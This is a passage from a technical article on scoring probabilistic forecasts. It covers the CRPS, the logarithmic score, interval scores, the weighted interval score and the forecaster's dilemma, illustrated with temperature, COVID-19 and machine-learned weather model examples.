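The Cramér distance requires more comparisons, because it compares each central interval of one distribution with the other's central intervals at every level. A's 50% interval, for instance, is compared with both the 50% and the 90% intervals of the right forecast. A single forecast's 90% interval should be wider than its 50% interval, so extra width counts as a difference in dispersion only if the wider interval has the same or a lower stated probability. A shift can count at any pair of levels, because the central intervals of a single distribution are always nested.

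The Cramér distance between A and the right forecast is 0.352, of which 0.326 is shift and 0.026 is dispersion. Dispersion is 7% of the Cramér distance, compared with 31% of the area validation metric. Resin and colleagues prove that, for two normal distributions, dispersion's share of the Cramér distance is never larger than its share of the area validation metric.

The squaring helps to explain why, because it shrinks small gaps between the cumulative curves proportionally more than large ones. Moving a normal distribution by one standard deviation opens a gap of up to 0.38, while doubling its standard deviation opens a gap of at most 0.16, because the curves still cross at the centre. Squaring turns these into 0.147 and 0.026. Over the whole range, doubling the spread adds 80% as much to the area validation metric as the move does, but only 34% as much to the Cramér distance.

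Resin and colleagues tested the method on climate models' simulations of extreme temperatures. They took the hottest temperature of each June, July and August from 1979 to 2005 and divided Europe's land into 136 grid cells. For each cell, they compared the observed distribution with those from 29 models, and averaged the distances.

Most models had a clear error in one direction, some too hot and others too cold, but the British model HadGEM2-ES was too hot in some places and too cold in others, so its upward and downward shifts were about equal. The average distance alone would not have shown these differences. The models' distributions were also consistently too wide. Dispersion made up a substantial part of the area validation metric for some models but was largely negligible in the Cramér distance, so the two measures ranked the models differently. Another British model, HadCM3, scored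 considerably worse under the area validation metric because its distributions were so wide.

An evaluator who cares about spread can't just replace the Cramér distance with the area validation metric, because that metric is not proper and a forecaster can sometimes score better on it by misstating the distribution. The Cramér distance does reflect differences in spread, which are hard to see mainly when the centre has moved as well. In the paper's other application, an experiment doubled the width of the answer categories in a survey about inflation. The respondents' average forecast became more dispersed, and dispersion made up 0.142 of the Cramér distance of 0.149.

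The same method can split the CRPS for a single outcome into dispersion and shift. The dispersion part is the score the forecast would have received if the outcome had been at the forecast's median, and the shift part is the rest. A's score of 1.99 is made up of 0.47 for dispersion and 1.52 for an upward shift. B's score of 0.73 is made up of 0.12 for dispersion and 0.61 for shift. Most of A's penalty comes from the position of its centre, although its dispersion part is about four times as large as B's.

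### The interval score

Many forecasters publish a few intervals instead of a whole distribution. The interval score needs only one central interval. If it runs from l to u and has a stated probability of 1 − α, the score is its width plus a penalty for any outcome outside it:

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearest end, if y is outside).

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so the penalty is 20 for each degree outside.

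| Forecast | Width | Distance outside | Penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.579 | 0 | 0 | 6.579 |
| B | 1.645 | 0.178 | 3.551 | 5.196 |
| C | 1.316 | 0.342 | 6.841 | 8.157 |

B has the best score, 5.20, even though its interval missed the outcome, because the miss was less than a fifth of a degree and the interval was a quarter as wide as A's. C missed by almost twice as much as B, and the penalty for that miss puts it behind A.

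The factor 2/α makes the score proper. If a forecaster lowers the bottom end of the interval slightly, the width always rises by that amount, while the penalty falls by 2/α times as much whenever the outcome is below the interval. The expected gain and loss balance when the probability of an outcome below the interval is α/2, which is 5% for a 90% interval. The same argument applies to the top end. Unlimited ranges have infinite width, so the die-rolling forecaster who passed the coverage tests would get an infinitely bad score.

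Like coverage, however, the interval score is the same wherever the outcome falls inside the interval. A would also have scored 6.58 at 23 °C. If A's distribution is right, its forecaster should expect an average score of 8.25, because occasional misses add large penalties. The result at 20 °C was therefore better than A's forecaster should expect by the interval score, but worse by the CRPS.

The ranking of the same three forecasts also depends on the interval level. At 80%, the outcome falls outside all three intervals, and the scores are 9.5 for A, 4.9 for B and 5.9 for C, which moves A from second place to last.

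### Combining several intervals with the median

The *weighted interval score* (WIS) reduces this dependence on a single level by combining several intervals with the median m. For K intervals, Bracher and colleagues use

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) ISₖ] / (K + ½),

where ISₖ is the interval score at the k-th level and αₖ is the probability outside that interval. The factor αₖ/2 cancels the 2/αₖ in the penalty, so each degree outside an interval adds the same amount at every level.

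The score calculated from the median and the 90% interval alone is 1.22 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.61 for C. Adding the median reverses the order of A and C because A's median was 3 degrees from the outcome and C's was only 1 degree away.

As the number of evenly spaced levels grows, the weighted interval score approaches the CRPS. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub in the United States, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions from many research groups, asked for the median and 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%. On this set, A would score 1.75, B 0.64 and C 0.70. These scores are somewhat lower than the CRPS because the hub's levels are unevenly spaced, with extra ones in the tails, but they rank the forecasts in the same order.

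Bracher and colleagues trace the ideas behind the weighted interval score to papers from 1968 and 1972, and note that a 2014 energy forecasting competition used a score equal to half of it. The score suited the pandemic because the numbers varied so much between places and over time that it was hard to fix categories in advance, as earlier flu competitions had done. It uses quantiles, which can describe a forecast of 20 deaths or 2,000 equally well.

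### Width, overprediction and underprediction

The weighted interval score is the sum of three parts. The first is the weighted width of the intervals. The second, overprediction, collects the penalties when the outcome is below an interval or the median, and the third, underprediction, collects those when it is above. For the version with the median and the 90% interval, the parts are:

| Forecast | Width | Overprediction | Underprediction | Weighted interval score |
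|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.219 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.219 |
| B | 0.055 | 0.452 | 0 | 0.507 |
| C | 0.044 | 0.561 | 0 | 0.605 |

The split describes A's off-centre hit more fully than a hit count or the interval score does. A's 90% interval incurred no penalty, so all of A's overprediction comes from the median. If the outcome had been 23 °C, only the width term of 0.219 would have remained. With the hub's 11 intervals, 20 °C falls inside A's 90% interval and the two wider ones but below the other eight, from 80% down, so overprediction makes up 1.33 of the total of 1.75.

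Bracher and colleagues split the interval score into width and penalties for two statistical models, KCDE and SARIMA, which forecast flu activity in the United States one week ahead in the 2016/17 season. The models' intervals were similarly wide, but SARIMA incurred larger penalties for outcomes outside them. Its average score was therefore worse, at 0.35 percentage points against 0.25 for KCDE. A coverage check would have favoured SARIMA, because its 80% intervals contained 88% of outcomes, while KCDE's contained all of them. KCDE's forecasts were closer to the outcomes, even though its intervals were too wide for their stated level.

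High overprediction does not prove bias, even over many forecasts. Bosse and colleagues warn that a well-calibrated forecaster can have different amounts of overprediction and underprediction. This happens when the distribution is skewed. In an exponential distribution, for instance, outcomes are equally likely to fall above and below the median, but those above it are typically much further away. The median's average underprediction is therefore 2.6 times its average overprediction, even if every forecast is ideal. For a symmetric distribution such as A's, the two should balance in the long run, so a persistent excess of overprediction would suggest that A's centres are too warm.

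The CRPS and the weighted interval score are in the units of the outcome, so they grow with the size of the quantity and its uncertainty. Days on which the ideal forecast has twice the usual standard deviation contribute twice as much to an ideal forecaster's average CRPS. In epidemic forecasts, large states and weeks with many cases dominate the average. Bracher and colleagues defend this, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur deserves a larger penalty than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. But they recommend looking at each forecast horizon separately, because long-range forecasts tend to have larger and more variable scores.

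### Machine-learned and physics-based weather models

The CRPS has also helped to compare weather models that output a single number. Researchers usually compare such models by squared error, but this may favour machine-learned models, which are often trained to minimise it. In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) therefore converted every model's output into forecast distributions by the same method, EasyUQ, and averaged the CRPS. EasyUQ finds the distributions that would have scored best in hindsight, among those where a higher model output never leads to a lower forecast. The resulting "potential CRPS" does not penalise a constant bias, such as always running 3 degrees too warm. On forecasts for 2020, Google DeepMind's machine-learned GraphCast beat the European Centre's physics-based model for pressure,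 temperature and wind speed at all five lead times, from one to ten days. Huawei's Pangu-Weather, also machine-learned, generally beat the physics-based model for pressure and wind but not for temperature. In these comparisons, all three models started from the same conditions. When they started from different analyses of the weather, the ranking for temperature depended on which analysis served as the truth.

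Newer machine-learning models produce ensembles, which evaluators can score directly. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) tested two of them on temperatures over land in 2022. Both beat the European Centre's raw ensemble on every proper score at every lead time, and beat a statistically corrected version by a smaller margin. For extreme rainfall, *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) compared a version of GraphCast with the American physics-based model HRRR, and found that the potential CRPS sometimes ranked them differently from the ordinary CRPS. A model can contain useful information about the weather even when its raw forecasts are too far from the outcomes.

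## Why proper scores can rank the same forecasts differently

A proper score S gives the true distribution Q the best expected score, so S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for any forecast P. This inequality does not determine how two flawed forecasts rank, because it only compares a forecast with Q. Real comparisons are nearly always between flawed forecasts. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, notes that forecasters rarely, if ever, achieve a perfect one. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) states that the ranking of imperfect forecasts will generally depend on the score.

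For the outcome of 20 °C, the measures described so far give these verdicts:

| Measure | A | B | C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% interval contains the outcome | Yes | No | No | A, then B and C level |
| Logarithmic score | 2.74 | 2.23 | 3.13 | B, A, C |
| CRPS | 1.99 | 0.73 | 0.78 | B, C, A |
| 90% interval score | 6.58 | 5.20 | 8.16 | B, A, C |
| Weighted interval score, 11 intervals | 1.75 | 0.64 | 0.70 | B, C, A |

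The four proper scores all put B first, so they disagree only about A and C. Those two were very close under the logarithmic score. C would have scored better than A at any temperature from 20.1 to 21.7 °C, so a reading a tenth of a degree warmer would have reversed their order. Under the CRPS, C scores better than A at every temperature below 21.9 °C. C's forecaster put the probability of 18 °C or less at about 1 in 30 trillion, but if the temperature had been 18 °C, C would have had the better CRPS, at 2.8 against 3.9 for A. The logarithmic score would have favoured A, at 4.7 against 28.1 for C.

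### Doubling the spread and halving it

A and C differ in both centre and spread. The effect of spread is easier to see when two forecasters both have the correct centre. Suppose the outcomes come from a standard normal distribution, and one forecaster states a standard deviation of 2 while the other states 0.5.

| Stated standard deviation | Expected logarithmic score | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
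| 0.5 | 2.23 | 0.61 |
| 1 (correct) | 1.42 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 0.66 |

The logarithmic score ranks the wide forecast above the narrow one, and the CRPS does the reverse. Du used pairs like this to show that strictly proper scores can disagree, but warned against inferring a general rule from them. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, worked out how general the pattern is.

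Under the CRPS, stating twice the true spread carries exactly twice the penalty of stating half of it, whatever the shape of the distribution. The penalty for a wrong forecast is the Cramér distance between the forecast and the truth, which stays the same if the two are swapped. Stating a spread of 2 when the truth is 1 therefore carries the same penalty as stating 1 when the truth is 2. Stretching both distributions by a factor of 2 doubles the distance, so this penalty is twice the penalty for stating ½ when the truth is 1. By the same argument, tripling the spread carries three times the penalty of dividing it by three.

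The logarithmic score has no such general rule, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence changes when the forecast and the truth are swapped. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the score penalises understating the spread more than overstating it by the same factor for the normal, exponential, Laplace, Weibull and gamma distributions. It penalises overstating more for the inverse gamma distribution, and both errors equally for the Cauchy distribution. It also penalises overstating the rate of a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts, more than understating it by the same factor. If the true mean is ten cases, a forecast mean of 20 adds 3.1 to the expected logarithmic score and a forecast mean of 5 adds 1.9.

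If a forecast distribution is right except that its centre is off by 1 degree, its expected CRPS is the same whether it is too warm or too cold. The same holds for the logarithmic score if the distribution is symmetric, but not in general if it is skewed. For example, the Gumbel distribution, a standard model for yearly extremes such as the heaviest day's rain, has a long upper tail and a steep lower side. Moving the forecast up by one unit of its scale adds 0.72 to the expected logarithmic score, while moving it down by one unit adds only 0.37. The upward move is worse because it leaves very little density on the lower side, where outcomes are still common.

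### Changes of rank in real forecasts

These differences are large enough to change the ranking of real forecasters. Buchweitz and colleagues compared forecasts from ten leading entrants in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The forecasts were of weekly deaths in each state, one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to March 2023. They ranked the forecasters on every task and averaged the ranks. The hub's own ensemble came first under both scores. SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete rose from sixth under the logarithmic score to second under the CRPS, while OliverWyman-Navigator fell from fourth to eighth.

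The width of the distributions explains much of the difference in rankings. On average, the four forecasters with the widest distributions ranked two places higher under the logarithmic score than under the CRPS, while the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places higher under the CRPS. Nobody in either group moved in the opposite direction. Some of the difference may instead come from how the researchers filled in the tails, which partly determines the logarithmic scores because the hub collected only quantiles.

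In the M5 Uncertainty Competition, teams forecast nine quantiles of retail sales. Among the leading entries, wide forecasts again did better under the logarithmic score and narrow ones under the CRPS.

A third test used 30 climate models' simulations of the hottest summer temperatures. The researchers first corrected each model's local average. In places where a model's spread was too wide, they then made it too narrow by the same factor, and the average Cramér distance fell for all 30 models. Where the spread was too narrow, they made it too wide by the same factor, and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence fell for all 30.

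Rankings can also change because the scores weight easy and hard cases differently. Suppose the correct standard deviation is 0.5 °C on calm days and 2 °C on unsettled days, and both are equally common. One forecaster's centres are off by one standard deviation on calm days only, and another's are off by one standard deviation on unsettled days only. Either set of errors adds 0.25 to the average logarithmic score, so the two forecasters tie. Under the CRPS, the errors on calm days add 0.07 to the average and those on unsettled days add 0.27. Buchweitz and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, a forecaster can improve an average CRPS by skipping the hard cases. Missing forecasts were common at the hub, where only 28 of 71 forecasters submitted full forecasts for at least 60% of the weeks in one evaluation.

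*Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) introduces a *scaled CRPS* designed to remove this weighting. It divides the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome by the average distance between two draws, then adds half the logarithm of that second average. At 20 °C the scaled scores are 1.50 for B, 1.79 for A and 1.82 for C. The logarithmic score gives the same order, although the scaled CRPS is computed entirely from distances. A therefore loses to C under the ordinary CRPS because that score measures A's miss in degrees, without allowing for how large an error A's forecaster expected.

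### Errors of equal size and opposite sign

An earlier paper, *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012), seems to contradict these results. It concluded that the logarithmic score favours the more uncertain of two flawed forecasts, while the CRPS favours neither. The spherical score, which divides the density at the outcome by a measure of the forecast's concentration, favours the less uncertain one.

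Machete compared forecasts whose errors are equal in size but opposite in direction. For example, if the true probability of rain is 70%, forecasts of 80% and 60% have expected logarithmic scores of 0.639 and 0.632. Lower is better, so the more cautious forecast ranks slightly ahead. The Brier score, which is what the CRPS becomes for a yes-or-no question, ranks the two equally because both are off by 10 percentage points.

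Two forecasts of a continuous quantity have mirror-image errors when one has too much density wherever the other has too little, by the same amount. Their cumulative curves are equally far from the true curve at every value, so the CRPS, which squares the gap, penalizes them equally. Doubling and halving the spread do not produce mirror-image errors. Both open a gap of up to 0.16 between the forecast's cumulative curve and the true one, but the gap from doubling extends over twice as wide a range of values, so its penalty is twice as large.

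Both sets of results are therefore correct, but they concern different questions. Bosse and colleagues cite Machete for the broader claim that the CRPS does not distinguish between overconfidence and underconfidence. That claim is wrong if overconfidence means too small a standard deviation, as it usually does in discussions of forecasts like B and C.

### Hedging against an uncertain spread

The asymmetries also affect what spread a forecaster should report when the future may differ from the past. Suppose past outcomes varied around A's centres with a standard deviation of 2 °C, but next season the standard deviation is equally likely to be 1 °C or 4 °C. If the forecaster issues normal distributions that all have the same spread, a stated standard deviation of 2.9 °C gives the best expected logarithmic score, while 2.3 °C gives the best expected CRPS.

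Buchweitz and colleagues present results of this kind as a challenge to the belief that proper scores rule out hedging. They prove that, under the logarithmic score, forecasters in this position should widen normal, exponential and several related distributions. In their exponential example, forecasters should also widen under the CRPS but narrow under the quadratic score, a continuous analogue of the Brier score. They should widen under the CRPS even though, for a fixed truth, it penalises a doubled spread more than a halved one. In this example the forecast is fixed and the truth varies, and the penalty for failing to anticipate a wide truth is twice that for failing to anticipate a narrow one.

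A forecaster who believes that 1 °C and 4 °C are equally likely can state a half-and-half mixture of the two distributions, and no other forecast has a better expected score under any proper rule. The best forecast depends on the choice of proper rule only when the forecaster cannot state this mixture, either because they have to use a single normal distribution or because they do not know the odds.

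The choice of score also affects the spread of a model fitted to past data. *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting* (2026) notes that researchers have trained several recent data-driven atmospheric models with the CRPS.

### Whether closeness deserves credit

The choice between the logarithmic score and the CRPS reflects an old dispute over whether a forecast should get credit for probability placed near the outcome but not on it. Bernardo argued in 1979 that people should judge a scientist's final conclusions only by the probability given to a small interval around the true value. Several statisticians, including Staël von Holstein in 1970, had already recommended scores that are "sensitive to distance".

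*A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) illustrates the case for taking distance into account with a wind farm whose output can fall in any of five bands. Two forecasters both give 60% to the middle band, which turns out to be right. The first splits the other 40% between the two neighbouring bands, and the second splits it between the lowest and the highest. Their logarithmic and quadratic scores are the same, but the *ranked probability score*, which is the CRPS for ordered categories, gives the first a penalty of 0.08 and the second a penalty of 0.16. Anyone planning around the farm's output would probably have preferred the first forecast. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) describes sensitivity to distance as essential when software grades medical images on an ordered scale.

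Defenders of the logarithmic score can reply that it would distinguish the two wind forecasters over time. If the output next falls in a neighbouring band, the forecaster who gave that band no probability gets an infinite penalty. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge this effect, but note that it depends on values near the outcome being more likely than distant ones. That is usually true of temperature or wind, but an evaluator with only a few forecasts may not see the effect.

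Football forecasters have had the same argument. Constantinou and Fenton argued in 2012 that a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is, so match forecasts need a score that reflects distance. In one of their examples, the home side wins. One forecast gave 57% to a home win, 33% to a draw and 10% to an away win, and the other gave 60%, 20% and 20%. They preferred the first forecast, although it gave less probability to the actual result. It also has the better ranked probability score, 0.195 against 0.200, where lower is better. They added that it would also have been a better guide for a bet against an away win.

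Wheatcroft objects that nobody can say which forecast was better without knowing the true probabilities for the match, so a score can't be tested by whether it agrees with intuition about one result. Wheatcroft simulated matches from known probabilities, using these examples and bookmakers' odds for real matches. The logarithmic score identified the perfect forecasts sooner than the ranked probability score or the Brier score did. This is good evidence for using the logarithmic score to find a correct model among wrong ones, but weaker evidence about how to rank forecasts that are all wrong or which errors matter most to users.

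### A forecast that scores best where it gave no probability

Du disputes the premise that the CRPS rewards probability near the outcome. For any forecast, the CRPS is best when the outcome falls at the median, even if the forecaster thought that outcome impossible.

Du's example uses forecasts with two peaks, which can occur when the temperature depends on whether a cold front arrives in time. Suppose a forecaster gives equal probability to about 18 °C and about 22 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C around each peak. The median is 20 °C, a temperature the forecaster considers practically impossible. A rival's forecast has the same shape but is 2 degrees warmer, with peaks at 20 and 24 °C.

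| Outcome of 20 °C | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks at 18 and 22 °C | 0.92 | 21.9 |
| Peaks at 20 and 24 °C | 1.04 | 0.4 |

The forecast that put almost no probability near 20 °C has the best CRPS. If the temperature were 20 °C every day, shifting this two-peaked forecast to minimise the CRPS would produce the forecast in the first row. The CRPS is still proper, because the true distribution would score better than both forecasts.

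The example is consistent with Staël von Holstein's theorem because the theorem defines distance narrowly. One forecast is "more distant" than another only if it has at least as much probability beyond every threshold on both sides of the outcome. Here the first forecast has more probability below 19 °C and the rival has more above 23 °C, so neither is more distant. Du notes that Staël von Holstein himself called the definition rather restrictive. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) adopts the same definition for scoring peer reviews.

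Du calls a score "implausible" if a forecast can score worse than its rival no matter how many times more density it gave the outcome. The CRPS, quadratic score and spherical score all have this property. This can happen even with normal distributions. C beats A at 18 °C, although A gave that outcome about 14 billion times the density that C did.

How damaging this is depends on how the forecast is used. At 18 °C, C's centre would have been 3 degrees off and A's 5 degrees off, so someone who had set the heating by the centres would have done better with C. Someone who had concluded from C that the temperature would stay above 19 °C would have been badly misled. The two-peaked example is harder to defend, because a person planning for either 18 or 22 °C might not have prepared for 20 °C. With a symmetric, single-peaked forecast such as A, B or C, the median is also the most likely value, so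 this problem does not arise.

### Outliers and changes of scale

Bolin and Wallin found only partly true another argument for the CRPS, that it resists outliers. As the outcome moves away from the centre of a normal forecast, the CRPS grows more slowly than the logarithmic score, but neither has an upper limit. For a Laplace forecast, which has heavier tails than a normal one, both scores grow in proportion to the distance.

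Bolin and Wallin give an example in which one large miss decides the ranking under both scores. The outcomes are 0 for the first quantity and 0.5 for the second. One model forecasts means of 0 and 5, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.8. The other forecasts means of 0 and 4.9, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.85. The first model is much more precise about the first quantity, and both are badly wrong about the second. Yet the other model has the lower average penalty under the logarithmic score (6.38 against 6.42) and under the CRPS (1.97 against 2.02), because its slightly smaller penalty for the large miss outweighs the first model's advantage on the first quantity. Bolin and Wallin also propose a version of the CRPS that ignores any distance beyond a fixed limit, which keeps the score proper and gives it a maximum penalty.

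Resistance to outliers is useful if the outlier comes from a faulty thermometer, but if the temperature really was 18 °C, that resistance hides how overconfident C was.

How the CRPS ranks forecasts also depends on the scale on which the evaluator measures the outcome. The wind's power, for instance, is proportional to the cube of its speed. Suppose one forecaster predicts a single value of 7 metres per second, another predicts 12.5, and the outcome is 10. The second forecaster has the better CRPS, because the errors are 3 for the first and 2.5 for the second. If the evaluator scores the cube of speed instead, the errors are 657 and 953, and the first forecaster does better. Du finds a similar reversal with two-peaked distributions of wind speed. The better forecast changes at a speed of 11.5 if the evaluator scores speed but at 11.9 if the evaluator scores its cube. The logarithmic score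 ranks forecasts the same way on either scale.

Du considers such reversals a reason to doubt the CRPS as a guide to decisions. They matter little when one scale is clearly relevant, since a power company can score forecasts on power and a sailing club can score them on speed. They are more serious when the choice of scale is arbitrary, because an evaluator could then reverse a ranking by redefining the quantity.

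### Which score suits which use

The logarithmic score is better for judging which of several models the data support, which is why Bosse and colleagues consider it more appropriate for statistical inference. It also suits betting, comparisons across cases with very different uncertainty, and forecasts of rare events that would do great harm if people thought them impossible. It is a poor choice when the evaluator has to guess the density, so the CRPS is preferable for small ensembles and the weighted interval score for lists of quantiles.

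The CRPS suits decisions in which losses grow roughly in proportion to the error, in units the user cares about. It also suits evaluators who care most about part of the range, such as temperatures high enough for a heat warning. Buchweitz and colleagues note that the CRPS stays proper when an evaluator gives those thresholds more weight, whereas simply weighting the logarithmic score by the outcome makes it improper.

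Machete would choose a score by the kind of error that users can best tolerate. For forecasts of drought in Britain, Machete recommends the logarithmic score, because water companies that underestimate the risk may do too little to limit use. For inflation, Machete recommends the spherical score, because overstating the probability of extreme inflation could make people rush to spend. The drought example is more convincing, because understating the probability of extreme inflation can also do harm, and a central bank worried about panic can explain a small probability instead of preferring forecasters who understate it.

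### Naming the score in advance

Each score has a defensible use, so anyone who chooses a score after seeing the outcome can often choose which forecast wins. For an outcome of 20 °C, A's forecaster could accurately cite coverage, the logarithmic score or the 90% interval score to claim a win over C, while C's forecaster could accurately cite the CRPS or the weighted interval score to claim the opposite.

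The remedy is to name the main score before the outcome is known, along with the details that can change a ranking: the scale of measurement, the levels of any intervals, the method for turning an ensemble into a density, and the treatment of missing forecasts. A second score of a different kind then shows whether the ranking depends on the choice of score. Du recommends always including the logarithmic score. Pairing it with the CRPS works well because the two respond differently to errors in spread. If a forecaster ranks much higher under the CRPS than under the logarithmic score, the evaluator should check for distributions that are too narrow and for a few outcomes with very low densities. In the opposite case, the distributions may be too wide.

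Agreeing beforehand to compare A and C by the CRPS would have meant accepting that C could score better even at 18 °C, while agreeing on the logarithmic score would have meant that a tenth of a degree could determine which did.

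## What a single outcome can and cannot show

Naming the score in advance determines how A, B and C rank at 20 °C, but a worse forecaster can still rank above a better one. Bröcker and Smith consider it "difficult, if not impossible" to evaluate a single probability forecast usefully, whichever score the evaluator chooses.

### How often the worse forecast wins

Suppose outcomes come from a standard normal distribution. One forecaster states exactly this distribution, and a rival states the same distribution centred half a standard deviation too high. When two normal forecasts have equal spreads, the one centred closer to the outcome scores better on both the logarithmic score and the CRPS. The midpoint between these two centres is 0.25, so the rival's forecast scores better than the correct one whenever the outcome is above 0.25, which happens 40% of the time.

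For an outcome y, the displaced forecast's logarithmic score is worse than the ideal one's by

1/8 − y/2.

This difference averages 0.125, but its standard deviation is 0.5, four times as large. Even a forecast displaced by a full standard deviation scores better than the ideal forecast on 31% of days, and one displaced by two standard deviations does so on 16%.

Overconfident forecasters win even more often. A forecaster with the correct centre but half the correct standard deviation gets a better logarithmic score than an ideal forecaster whenever the outcome falls within 0.68 correct standard deviations of the centre, which happens on half of all days. Under the CRPS, the overconfident forecaster wins 45% of the time. Its average score is worse because it loses by larger margins than it wins, but a single comparison is close to a coin toss, and only a longer record reduces the effect of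 luck.

### How far one outcome should change the odds

One outcome still provides some evidence, and the logarithmic score measures how much. Treat A and B as rival hypotheses about the distribution that the noon temperature came from. By Bayes' rule,

odds of A against B after the outcome = odds before × p_A(y)/p_B(y),

where p_A(y) and p_B(y) are the densities that the forecasts gave to the outcome. The ratio of densities is called the *Bayes factor*, and its natural logarithm is B's logarithmic score minus A's.

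At 20 °C, B's score was better by 0.51, which is a factor of about 1.7 in B's favour. Someone who had thought A four times as likely to be right as B, perhaps because A's forecaster had a better record, should lower the odds for A from 4 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1, or from 80% to 71% if A and B are the only possibilities. That person should still prefer A, even though B scored better under all four proper scores.

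Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, connect the same ratio with the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. When choosing between two fully specified distributions, a test based on the ratio of their densities detects the alternative at least as often as any other test with the same rate of false alarms. The CRPS does not measure evidence in this sense. It ranked C well ahead of A at 20 °C, but the Bayes factor favours A over C by about 1.5.

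One outcome can be strong evidence against a forecast under which it was nearly impossible, but it is seldom strong evidence for a forecast under which it was likely. No temperature could have favoured B over A by a factor of more than 6.8, which happens at about 20.9 °C, because A also gave a reasonable density to every temperature that was likely under B. The factor in A's favour has no such limit. At 18 °C it would have been about 720,000, enough to turn odds of 1,000 to 1 for B into odds of 720 to 1 for A.

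The evidence at 18 °C is mostly against the shape of B's tails, and is weaker on whether B's centre and standard deviation were sensible. With the heavier tails described earlier, the factor drops to 13.

A single election result also does little to separate moderate forecasts, but it can count heavily against extreme ones. In *Why forecast an election that's too close to call?*, the statistician Gelman (2024) compares two forecasts of the 2016 US presidential election. FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 30% chance of winning, and *The New York Times* gave him 15%. Trump's win favours FiveThirtyEight by a factor of only 2, and Gelman calls the result "just one roll of the dice". The same result favours FiveThirtyEight by a factor of 30 over forecasts that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance. Gelman thinks that past results can rule out only forecasts that extreme.

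This all assumes that the forecasts were made before the outcome. Suppose 101 people each forecast a different temperature from 15.0 to 25.0 °C, 0.1 °C apart, with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. The person who picked 20.0 °C gave the outcome a density 37 times as high as B did. But someone in the group was bound to be right, and the average density at 20 °C across all 101 forecasts was about 0.10 per degree, slightly less than B's 0.11. Anyone who notices only the winner will greatly overestimate the winner's skill.

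### The forecaster's dilemma

Public discussion often selects forecasts in much this way. Lerch and colleagues list headlines published after the 2008 financial crisis about economists who had predicted it, one of whom *The New York Times* called "Dr. Doom". Forecasters also attract attention when they fail to predict a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for not warning the public before the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

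If people evaluate forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma* and demonstrate it with 10,000 simulated outcomes. As in Gneiting and colleagues' model, μ stands for what an informed forecaster can know each day. Here μ has a variance of 1/3, and the outcome is normally distributed around μ with a variance of 2/3. The ideal forecaster states that distribution, and the climatological forecaster states a standard normal distribution every day. An "extremist" knows μ but always sets the centre 2.5 units too high. The table compares average scores over all outcomes with those over the highest 5% of outcomes, which are above 1.64.

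| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% | Logarithmic score, all outcomes | Logarithmic score, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Climatological | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst over all outcomes, but an evaluator who looks only at extreme outcomes would rank the extremist first under both scores.

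The ideal forecaster loses because an extreme outcome is usually partly signal and partly luck, which nobody can forecast. On days when the outcome is 2, μ averages only 0.67, so the ideal forecast's centre is too low by 1.33 on average. The extremist's centre averages 3.17 on those days, which is too high by 1.17. An outcome of 2 is at about the 95th percentile of an ideal forecast centred at 0.67. Selecting events for being extreme therefore also selects events that fell far from the centre of sound forecasts.

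The dilemma is less serious when outcomes are more predictable. If μ accounted for 90% of the variance instead of a third, the ideal forecast's centre would average 1.8 when the outcome was 2, and the extremist's would average 4.3. The ideal forecaster would then beat the extremist on extreme days too. Lerch and colleagues expect the dilemma to matter most where outcomes are hard to predict, as with earthquakes and the economy.

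The same selection happens in business. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then checks whether its forecast had predicted such high demand. If the shop checks only on days like that, its forecasts will seem too low even if they are calibrated.

Selecting by outcome also gives forecasters a reason to misstate what they believe. If the evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, a forecaster who believes the density g gets the best expected score by stating

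f(y) = w(y)g(y) / ∫ w(x)g(x) dx.

Suppose A's forecaster will be evaluated only if the temperature reaches 26 °C. The weight is then 1 from 26 °C upwards and 0 below. Since a cooler day won't be evaluated, the best strategy is to cut off everything below 26 °C and rescale the rest. A forecaster who believes that such heat has a 6.7% chance should therefore forecast it as certain.

A study by Denrell and Fang, cited by Lerch and colleagues, found evidence of this pattern in *The Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. Economists who did better on extreme outcomes tended to do worse over all outcomes.

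Grouping cases by the forecast avoids the problem. Outcomes average 1 on days when an ideal forecaster's centre is 1, but they also average 1 on days when the extremist's centre is 3.5, so the exaggeration is obvious.

### Weighted scores for extreme events

Users who care most about heatwaves or recessions can emphasise them without selecting by outcome, by giving more weight to part of the range instead. The *threshold-weighted CRPS* puts the weight inside the integral:

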